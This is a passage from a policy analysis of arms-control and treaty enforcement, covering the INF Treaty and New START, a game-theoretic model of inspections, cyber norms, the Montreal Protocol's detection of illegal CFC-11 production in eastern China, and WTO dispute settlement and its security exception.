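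Punishing Russia was probably only one reason for the US withdrawal. China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles of the banned range, so American commanders in Asia had their own reasons to want the treaty gone. The Federation of American Scientists notes that only 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that would have broken it. The US Army first sent a launcher for such missiles abroad in 2024, to the Philippines, where the main concern was China. Russia thus faced few consequences for its breach in the first years after the treaty ended.

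### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and had to report whenever it moved a weapon covered by the treaty. The two exchanged more than 25,000 such notifications in 15 years, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

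Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, interprets the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. If so, Russia was using the treaty as leverage in another dispute rather than responding to a breach.

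The United States responded in kind by withholding its own data, stopping most notifications and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, and it offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again. This measured punishment denied Russia information about US forces without ending the limits, but it failed to restore Russian compliance.

Without inspections, each side had more trouble showing that it had kept to the limits. The United States thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, but had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats an older Russian claim that the United States exceeded a launcher limit by 101, mainly by no longer counting 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers that it had converted.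 Inspections had not settled this dispute, because it was partly about whether the United States could reverse the conversions.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a new one. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump's arms control official Thomas DiNanno said a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, pointing to China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. DiNanno's objections would have applied even if Russia had complied fully, so the treaty's lapse is poor evidence of a willingness to punish violations.

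The US Navy soon began loading more missiles onto some submarines (Semafor, *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that the US and Russia can both add warheads fairly quickly and may now plan for the worst about each other. At the end of September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

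Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that their declaration set no deadline or negotiating format and did not commit them to a new treaty. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China, which has over 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make deep cuts before it accepts limits. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders also pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Putin is under an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court.

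### Why rivals accept so little inspection

Reciprocity works only if each side can tell when the other cheats. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why rivals so often refuse inspections that would reveal cheating. In its model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a division of whatever the two dispute or takes a costly action, such as counter-arming or war. Under an agreement, the first state agrees not to arm in return for a better offer, which it loses if it is caught cheating. Punishment in the model is therefore a form of reciprocity.

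An agreement has to satisfy two conditions. The first is transparency: the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay. If the arming state admits no inspectors, this requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

τ is the probability of detecting an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded, λ is the probability that an attempt succeeds in one period, and k is the cost of an attempt. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. S is the value that the agreement saves by preventing an arms race or war. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than after being caught and punished. The left side is the most that a state that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

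For example, let δ be 0.9 and let everything in dispute be worth 10 over all periods. A conflict now would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the arming state with 3, destroying 2, so S is 2. With new weapons, the arming state could secure 9, which makes G 6. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 30% of the time. The condition becomes

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2 ≥ −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 6,

which holds when τ is at least 0.78. If satellites and spies detect 80% of attempts, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors. If they detect only 50%, they need inspectors.

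The second condition is security. Inspectors may also learn where air defences are weak or where leaders sleep, which makes attacking more attractive to the state that sent them. An agreement is possible only if the amounts each side could get by abandoning it add up to no more than the total of 10. In the example, the arming state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 4.2 to it. The monitoring state could keep all the disputed benefits for one period and then attack, which is worth 1 + 0.9*W*, where *W* is its value from a conflict with the inspected state. Suppose that inspections raise detection to 90% and *W* from 5 to 5.2. The two amounts then add up to 9.9, so an agreement is possible. If the inspections reveal so much that *W* rises to 6, the amounts add up to 10.6, and no agreement can satisfy both sides.

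In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing useful in war, however tempting it is to cheat. They conclude that the temptation to cheat cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. The trade-off between transparency and security can explain it, because even states that intend to comply may refuse inspections that would reveal information useful in war.

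The main example is Iraq before 2003. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes, but that office also protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups against him. Iraq obstructed inspections at these sites, and the United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

The trade-off can ease, as it did during the INF Treaty negotiations. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. From 1986 it proposed continuous access to only one production site, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than protecting military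 power. Vaynman adds in a later book that political change, such as a new leader, can make states willing to take this kind of risk. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985, so better inspection design may not be the only reason the trade-off eased.

The end of the INF Treaty fits the model less well. In the model, the monitoring state never detects a breach that hasn't happened, and both sides know when it has detected one, whereas the United States and Russia argued for years about the range of one missile. The model explains why states sign an agreement better than how long they take to respond to a breach.

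Neutral inspectors who reported only whether a state had complied could in theory remove the trade-off. But the state would have to trust them to keep its secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to.

### Technology with civilian uses

Monitoring is harder when a technology has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the difficulty depends on two variables.

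Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect how hard it is to reach an agreement limiting it. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors must go further inside a facility to detect a breach. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. If a country uses it everywhere, inspectors who check one use will see many others, and the risk of espionage rises. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is widely used, because inspections then have to be intrusive and also reveal a great deal.

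Battleships were easy to tell from merchant ships and came from a few known yards. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders cannot tell an enrichment plant's purpose from its appearance. But most countries have few such plants or none, which helps explain why states accept IAEA inspectors in them. Software used to break into computers looks much like software used to test their security, and nearly every organisation has computers. Advanced AI models are similarly widespread and hard to classify by purpose, although the data centres that train them are much easier to find.

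### Cyber norms without inspectors

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under these norms, governments should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. In 2025 states agreed to create a permanent forum to discuss them, but the forum has no power to investigate an attack or name a culprit.

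Inspecting cyber weapons would involve an extreme version of the trade-off between transparency and security. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* points out that inspectors can count the explosives in a warehouse without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses its value once the target knows about it. Attackers often rely on a software flaw that the target could fix once an inspector reported it.

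Victim governments and private security companies investigate cyberattacks themselves. The legal scholar Deeks lists espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution among the tools that states use against rivals in place of a binding agreement.

| Conduct | State blamed | Public response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of American companies' secrets, before 2015 | China | US indictment of five officers in 2014, then a threat of sanctions | Chinese pledge in 2015 to stop theft for commercial gain; later US accusations of new theft |
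| Ukrainian power cut, 2015 | Russia | US indictment of Russian officers in 2020 | More attacks on Ukraine's power grid |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | North Korea | Joint public blame after seven months, then an indictment and sanctions | Continued North Korean theft through hacking |
| NotPetya, malware that wiped computers in many countries, 2017 | Russia | Joint public blame after eight months, then sanctions and indictments | More destructive attacks, especially in Ukraine |

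The Chinese pledge is the best evidence for these methods. Security researchers recorded fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies around that time, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge, while Xi was reorganising the army and prosecuting corrupt officers who may have sold stolen secrets. American pressure probably contributed, though it is unclear how much.

Indictments rarely lead to a trial because the accused stay in their own countries. An exception was Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium arrested in 2018 and sent to the United States. A court there sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Indictments still give other governments detailed evidence, and they may restrict where intelligence officers can travel. The European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in 2020, on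 six people and three organisations, but travel bans and frozen bank accounts do little to a military intelligence service.

Governments have also held back from punishing hacking to protect other interests. In late 2025 the United States reportedly dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American phone companies, to avoid endangering a trade truce. The hacking was mainly espionage, which the UN norms do not clearly forbid, so the case is better evidence of the risks of punishing China than of how states enforce the norms.

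Governments seldom announce that they have answered a cyberattack with one of their own, so the public record may understate enforcement. Secret retaliation may deter the state that suffers it, but other states cannot learn from it which conduct is unacceptable. The known responses to attacks on infrastructure have been slow and mild. High stakes have therefore not been enough to produce strong enforcement where culprits can deny responsibility and powerful states can retaliate.

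### Whether great powers have ever given up something valuable

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager) argues that major powers have never clearly restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and it addresses three apparent exceptions. The great powers could ban biological weapons because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent and because biological weapons could harm the side that used them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but it restricted deployment rather than development, and military planners saw little use for such weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have worked well enough to change the balance of power, and the United States left it when the technology improved.

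*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together when it negotiated the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The administration therefore did not accept the limits only because it thought missile defence was useless. But both sides kept offensive missiles that could still deter an attack, so each had a substitute for the defences the treaty restricted.

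States may also abandon restraint when a weapon becomes useful again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave up anti-personnel landmines when they joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they decided they might need mines to defend their borders. All five gave the required six months' notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They broke no rule, so there was no breach to punish. These are not great powers, so they do not test the claim directly, but they show that states can lawfully leave a norm behind when the stakes are high.

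The INF Treaty is consistent with the claim, even though the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of modern missiles under inspection. Both kept missiles on submarines and aircraft, and long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. New START did not stop the United States or Russia from developing new weapons, and both kept more than enough warheads to retaliate, so giving up some did little to weaken them.

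The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a stronger counterexample. Many admirals still regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon at sea, yet the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships and limited the size and guns of new ones. As Coe and Vaynman explain, the powers needed no inspectors because a large warship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. The limits held until the mid-1930s, when Japan gave notice that it would leave. The powers moved money into other ships and aircraft. A defender of the claim could call these substitutes, but in 1922 nobody had shown that aircraft could replace a battle fleet.

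The claim is hard to disprove, because a critic can nearly always find a substitute for a weapon that states agreed to limit, or decide afterwards that the weapon was not very powerful. It is fairer to judge a weapon's importance by what governments believed when they signed. By that standard, the naval treaty shows that great powers can limit, for more than a decade, a weapon they consider vital, if they may keep what they already have and can check on one another without inspectors.

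## The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. No state's survival depends on these chemicals, and companies rather than governments make most of them, so national-security stakes and state primacy are both low. Every country has joined, and the treaty has ended 99.5% of the use of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Yet in the 2010s, factories secretly made large amounts of a banned CFC for several years, and the treaty's reporting system did not detect it.

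### What happens when a state falls behind

Each member reports once a year how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. The treaty limits production and also consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Ten tonnes of a gas that is one tenth as harmful count as one "ozone-depleting potential" (ODP) tonne. Other countries' trade records can reveal that a country has misreported its imports or exports, but not that it is secretly producing chemicals for its home market.

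If a member exceeds its limit, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member states. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Annex II* (1998) sets out how a case can begin. Another member can submit a complaint with supporting evidence, and the treaty's secretariat must forward it to the accused government within two weeks. The secretariat can also raise a case itself, and a government can report its own failure. The committee may collect information inside a country only if that country invites it.

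The committee usually negotiates a plan with yearly targets, which the annual meeting of all members then adopts. Israel, for example, reported in 2025 that it had consumed 4.33 ODP tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in 2024, against a limit of 1.6. HCFCs are the milder gases that first replaced CFCs, and the treaty is now phasing them out too. UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* records that Israel was preparing a plan to return to compliance.

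UNEP's *Annex V* allows the members to respond to a breach with assistance, a caution or the suspension of treaty rights, including rights to trade and to funding. Developing countries could lose money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. When a state falls behind, the members often warn that exporters may have to stop supplying it with the chemicals, but they have rarely gone beyond this warning.

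The treaty is harsher on non-members. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with them, so a country that refused to join would lose both suppliers and customers.

### Russia in the 1990s

Industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. In 1995, Russia and four other eastern European states warned that they might not meet their obligations. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* records that the treaty's members treated this warning as a self-report. They asked Russia for more data and a timetable, and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions.

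Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because it counted as an industrialised country. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered up to $60 million to help Russian companies switch to other chemicals. Donors also paid to close Russia's factories for CFCs and halons, a related group of fire-fighting gases. These factories held half of the world's capacity to make the chemicals, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. They stopped production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

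Russia's CFC consumption fell by 41% between 1995 and 1996, from 20,990 to 12,345 ODP tonnes. The World Bank put Russia's production of all ozone-depleting substances at 118,000 tonnes in 1990 and 12,070 in 1998, but much of that fall would have happened without the treaty because the economy was collapsing. The money mattered most at the end, because demolishing idle factories kept them from reopening when the economy recovered.

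Russia's case broadly fits the managerial school's account of non-compliance. The response was mostly aid, but the export restrictions were enforcement, and Russia knew the funding depended on its cooperation. Members were even more lenient when Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs in 2009 to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* found a breach but required no further action, because Russia had already tightened its rules.

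### A gas that should have been disappearing

Members had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the treaty required all production to end by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year.

Scientists can estimate total emissions of CFC-11 by measuring how much of it is in the air. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks down a little under 2% of that amount each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the air held almost 6 million tonnes, so about 100,000 tonnes broke down annually. The total fell by only about half that much each year because roughly 50,000 tonnes a year were still entering the air. After 2012 the total fell only half as fast, although the breakdown rate had hardly changed, so emissions must have risen.

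Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) did this calculation in detail in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, using measurements from remote stations. They estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000, plus or minus 5,000.

New, unreported production was the explanation left after the researchers considered innocent causes of the apparent increase in emissions. A change in high-altitude winds could slow the breakdown of the gas, and simulations suggested that this might account for up to half of the increase. It also could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. Faster leaks from old foam were improbable because the leak rate would have had to double over 15 years. The demolition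 of old buildings was also an unlikely source, because it should have released the gas first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling.

Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the source of the CFC-11 was in eastern Asia. Winds carry industrial gases from there to the observatory each autumn, and after 2012, CFC-11 levels at the observatory began to rise and fall with those gases.

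### Tracing the source to eastern China

Before scientists had located the source of the CFC-11, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using the chemical. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded from talks with executives that this was common practice across the industry. Because the companies were admitting to a crime, their statements are convincing evidence about their own conduct, but less convincing about their competitors'. Laboratory tests later that year confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies the group had investigated.

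Independent evidence of the scale of the emissions came in May 2019 from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Researchers combined the stations' measurements with weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that eastern China emitted around 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces. This was at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, partly because much of the world has no station close enough.

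Self-reporting under the treaty did not reveal the breach because the producers were hiding from their own government. One plant operated behind a seafood workshop. Even if Chinese officials reported everything they knew, the national figures would have been wrong. Inspectors who visited only declared factories would probably have missed these plants too.

The scientists who detected the breach belonged to research networks with no formal role in enforcing the treaty. They could measure the gas without any government's permission because it spreads around the world. Their samples revealed no military secrets, so the transparency-security trade-off did not arise. Emissions began to rise around 2013, but the finding was not published until five years later, and even then the measurements could not identify individual factories.

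### How China and the other members responded

Chinese authorities destroyed two illegal CFC-11 plants in July 2018, within weeks of the campaigners' report, and a third in May 2019. They inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018, and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000, for using CFC-11. These figures come from the government's account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). The authorities also began monitoring the supply of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 companies produced it, as a by-product, and the ministry stationed inspectors at all of them.

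The fines were too small to deter anyone by themselves. CFC-11 cost about $150 a tonne less than the alternative, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. Cooling Post reports that the company in China's first criminal case over CFC-11 had bought and used 849.5 tonnes. At that price difference, it would have saved about $127,000, while the average fine in 2018 was around $33,000. Confiscation and the risk of prison were probably stronger deterrents.

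China also disputed the size of the problem, saying its inspectors had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam, China Daily reported in 2019. Officials had found about 43 tonnes of the gas at the three illegal plants, far below the extra 7,000 tonnes that eastern China was emitting each year. Most of the gas stays in the foam at first, so production exceeds emissions, and later estimates put unreported production worldwide at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. The inspectors evidently missed most of the production or arrived after it had stopped.

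The other members imposed no penalty on China and never formally found it in non-compliance. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that in 2018 they put off punitive action until the findings had been independently verified. Chinese companies had broken the rule and the Chinese government said it was pursuing them, so other governments had less reason to confront it.

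Emissions nevertheless fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. The pandemic cannot have caused the fall, which came before 2020.

It is not certain that exposure caused the fall. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of another CFC that factories may produce alongside CFC-11 had begun to drop one to two years before the fall. This suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018, partly before the scientists published their finding in May 2018. China was closing many polluting factories at the time for other reasons. The publicity may have sped up a decline already under way, and it probably made a revival less likely.

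### Monitoring or cheap substitutes

Good monitoring is only one possible reason for the treaty's success. Safer chemicals became available early and at a modest cost, so most companies gave up little by complying. A few large firms, led by the American company DuPont, dominated production in the 1980s and could profit from selling the replacements. The trade ban also gave reluctant governments a reason to join. If these conditions explain the result, the treaty would have worked nearly as well with poor monitoring.

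The CFC-11 episode helps separate these explanations. The treaty's reporting system and trade rules were the same before and after 2012. But in 2013 China had to begin limiting HCFCs, including the foam makers' main legal alternative to CFC-11. The limits probably made that gas scarcer or more expensive, which would have given foam makers more reason to use CFC-11 just as cheating increased. The violators were also small workshops that, unlike the large companies of the 1980s, had no replacement to sell. Compliance thus seems to have depended heavily on a cheap substitute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager make a similar argument about limits on military technology.

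Policing is a more likely cause of the episode's end than substitutes. For substitutes to have ended it, CFC-11 would have had to lose its price advantage by 2019, and there is no sign that it did. Policing was easier because a raw material came from only sixteen sources, which are much easier to watch than thousands of foam makers. Industry concentration also helped. Ten legal producers of an HCFC set up a hotline and offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production, since they had a commercial interest in stopping competitors who ignored the rules.

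Trade leverage probably contributed little in this case, because China was already a member and most of the known use was domestic. The ban on trade with non-members still matters for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that warm the climate but do not harm ozone. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. From 2033, members that have ratified it may not trade in HFCs with those that have not.

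### Gaps that remain

The illegal production left CFC-11 in buildings and appliances, and it will leak out over decades. Nobody knows how much there is, and estimates range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Scientists expect it to have only a limited effect on the ozone layer if production does not resume, but EIA (2021) argues that the members need to find out how much there is to be sure that the ozone layer will recover.

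HFC-23 has a similar reporting problem. Factories create this powerful greenhouse gas when they make HCFC-22, and the treaty does not control HCFC-22 used as a raw material for other products, as the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) notes. HFC-23 can therefore continue to escape even after air conditioners no longer use HCFC-22. At the members' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, reported emissions still did not match estimates from the atmosphere, according to KT Press. Independent measurement has again revealed a failure of self-reporting, but this time no one has yet traced the difference to particular factories.

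Regional monitoring also remains incomplete. China planned to build its own network of monitoring stations from 2021 and start measurements in 2022. A national network makes cheating riskier for companies, but it reassures other governments only if outside scientists can use the data. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that a group of civil society organisations at the Kigali meeting was still asking for action on regional monitoring gaps and HFC-23.

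Funding is also shrinking. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new, allAfrica later reported. The previous three-year round provided a record $965 million. The fund also pays for the licensing and reporting systems that poorer governments use to control their own companies, so a shortfall could weaken compliance and the detection of breaches.

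## Trade and financial rules

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that have not joined it, while the World Trade Organization (WTO) allows higher tariffs on exports from members that break its rules. WTO rulings are legally binding, but a government that loses a case can now block it before it leads to a penalty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Yet governments rewrite their laws to get off its public lists, because being listed makes foreign banks and investors wary of a country.

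### From a complaint to retaliation

Only governments can bring WTO cases. The complaining government first asks for consultations, and if these fail within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats. The members then adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Before 1995, adoption required consensus, so an accused government could block a ruling against itself.

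The losing government gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it fails, the complainant may ask to retaliate, usually with tariffs on the violator's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the harm the breach is causing.

A dispute over meat labels went through almost every stage of the World Trade Organization's dispute process. American law required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies therefore had to keep Canadian and Mexican animals separate from American ones, and many bought fewer of the imported animals or paid less for them.

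| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Canada and Mexico complain | December 2008 |
| A panel finds a breach | November 2011 |
| The Appellate Body confirms a breach | June 2012 |
| The United States revises the rule | May 2013 |
| The Appellate Body finds the revised rule in breach too | May 2015 |
| Arbitrators set the amount of retaliation | 7 December 2015 |
| Congress repeals the rule for beef and pork | 18 December 2015 |

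The arbitrators compared actual export revenue with what it would have been without the rule. In a simplified example, a country that would have sold a million cattle at $1,000 each sells 900,000 at $950. Its revenue falls from $1,000 million to $855 million, so it may block up to $145 million of the violator's goods a year. Canada asked for C$3.07 billion and Mexico for US$713 million, but both had included losses from the lower prices their farmers received at home. The arbitrators counted only lost exports and allowed C$1.055 billion and US$228 million, together just over US$1 billion a year. Congress repealed the rule 11 days later, before either country had raised a tariff.

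WTO retaliation does not cover past harm. If exporters lost about the same amount each year from March 2009, when the rule took full effect, they had lost nearly $7 billion by the time it was repealed, and they recovered none of it. The Cato Institute (2019) complained that slow litigation gave governments a "free pass" of three years or more for illegal protection.

Canada and Mexico also bought about a third of American exports, which gave them leverage that most complainants lack. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators authorized it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not lift the restrictions. Governments seem to anticipate this difference in leverage. Bown (2005) cites his earlier study of disputes between 1973 and 1994, which found that countries tended to choose illegal protection over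 a legal alternative when the trading partner it hurt was too weak to retaliate.

### Which breaches become cases

A company that loses a foreign market has to persuade its own government to complain. For *Litigation for Sale*, Brutger (2022) interviewed 38 trade experts about how companies do this. One government lawyer told him that officials do not learn of trade problems until the industry reports them, as Dai's account would predict. Companies also hold the sales data that prove the harm, and an American official estimated that gathering facts accounts for half to three quarters of the cost of a case.

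Companies pay for much of the enforcement of trade rules. Their help matters because a case costs a government around $1 million a year, and the budget of the US Trade Representative's office was about $47.5 million when Brutger's source reported it. Before the United States challenged European restrictions on genetically modified food, the chief executives of several companies met American trade officials and agreed to support the litigation. The companies then paid for and completed a long list of research and legal tasks. One of them, Monsanto, had 15 products at stake.

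The government still decides whether to file. It may refuse because a case would damage relations with the other country, or because the same legal argument could later be used against its own policies. Complainants win nearly 90% of cases, which reflects how governments choose their cases at least as much as how strict the judges are. Many other trade barriers never reach the WTO, so the success rate is a poor measure of how often breaches draw a response.

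Electoral rules help explain which governments file trade disputes. According to *Domestic Institutions, Trade Disputes, and the Monitoring and Enforcement of International Law* (Betz, 2018), some electoral rules make a government more responsive to interest groups and so more willing to bring a case on behalf of an injured industry. Companies that expect the government to act then have more reason to look for breaches and report them. Betz's earlier dissertation, *Trading Interests* (2015), found that governments filed more disputes when their institutions favoured narrow interests.

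The same responsiveness can also make a government break the rules. In *Democratic differences*, Rickard (2010) found that between 1980 and 2003 democracies with majoritarian elections or single-member districts were more likely to violate trade agreements. A legislator who depends on one district has equally strong reasons to protect its steel mill from imports and to open foreign markets for its farmers. A government's record of filing complaints is therefore poor evidence that it respects the rules.

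### The security exception

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether each member or a WTO panel decides if these conditions are met. A government that decides for itself can excuse any tariff by calling it a security measure, but a panel's trade experts may overrule a government on its own defence.

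A panel first ruled on the question in April 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory by road and rail on the way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no authority to judge a security measure, and the United States, which took part as a third country, agreed.

The panel rejected Russia's argument. It held that whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact, which a panel can check. A government may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have at least a plausible connection to those interests. The panel then found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions met the test. Russia therefore won the case, and neither country appealed.

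In 2018 Donald Trump imposed American tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened national security. In December 2022 WTO panels applied the same kind of test to these tariffs and ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The panels accepted that the world had too much steel capacity, but not that this amounted to an emergency in international relations. Joe Biden's administration replied that the WTO has no authority over national security and that the United States would not remove the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which by then had no members. Trump raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries in 2025.

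Other governments had not waited for the rulings. The European Union put tariffs on €2.8 billion of American goods in June 2018, three weeks after the metal tariffs reached its exporters. China had responded even faster to the tariffs on its own exports. These responses took far less time than the seven-year labelling case, but panels later ruled that China's and Türkiye's retaliation was itself illegal. The security claim thus moved punishment outside the WTO, where each government decided for itself which rules had been broken and how much to retaliate.

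### A court without judges

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and appointments require consensus. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and in December 2019 membership fell below three. The United States objected that members missed their deadlines and created obligations that governments had never accepted, especially on duties against unfairly cheap imports. Biden kept the block in place, as Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, and called for wider reform instead.

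A government that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to a court that cannot hear cases, which stops members from adopting the panel's ruling and therefore from authorising retaliation. Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, reports that this has happened to most panel rulings. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Okim and Akpamgbo (2025) examine this agreement in *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. The United States has not joined, so the agreement does not bind it.

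On 24 February 2026, the United States blocked for the 95th time a proposal from 130 WTO members to start filling the seats on the Appellate Body. At the same meeting, it appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act to that body, which has no members to hear the case (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). American officials repeated in April that their "fundamental concerns" remained unresolved (USTR, 2026, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*). The United States blocked the proposal for the 98th time on 23 June (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*).

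Security claims only partly explain why the WTO enforces less than it did. The block on appointments to its Appellate Body began before any panel had ruled on Article XXI, and it also protects ordinary subsidies and tariffs from enforcement. But the two problems reinforce each other, because a government that regards a ruling on its security as illegitimate has less reason to restore the body that could confirm it.

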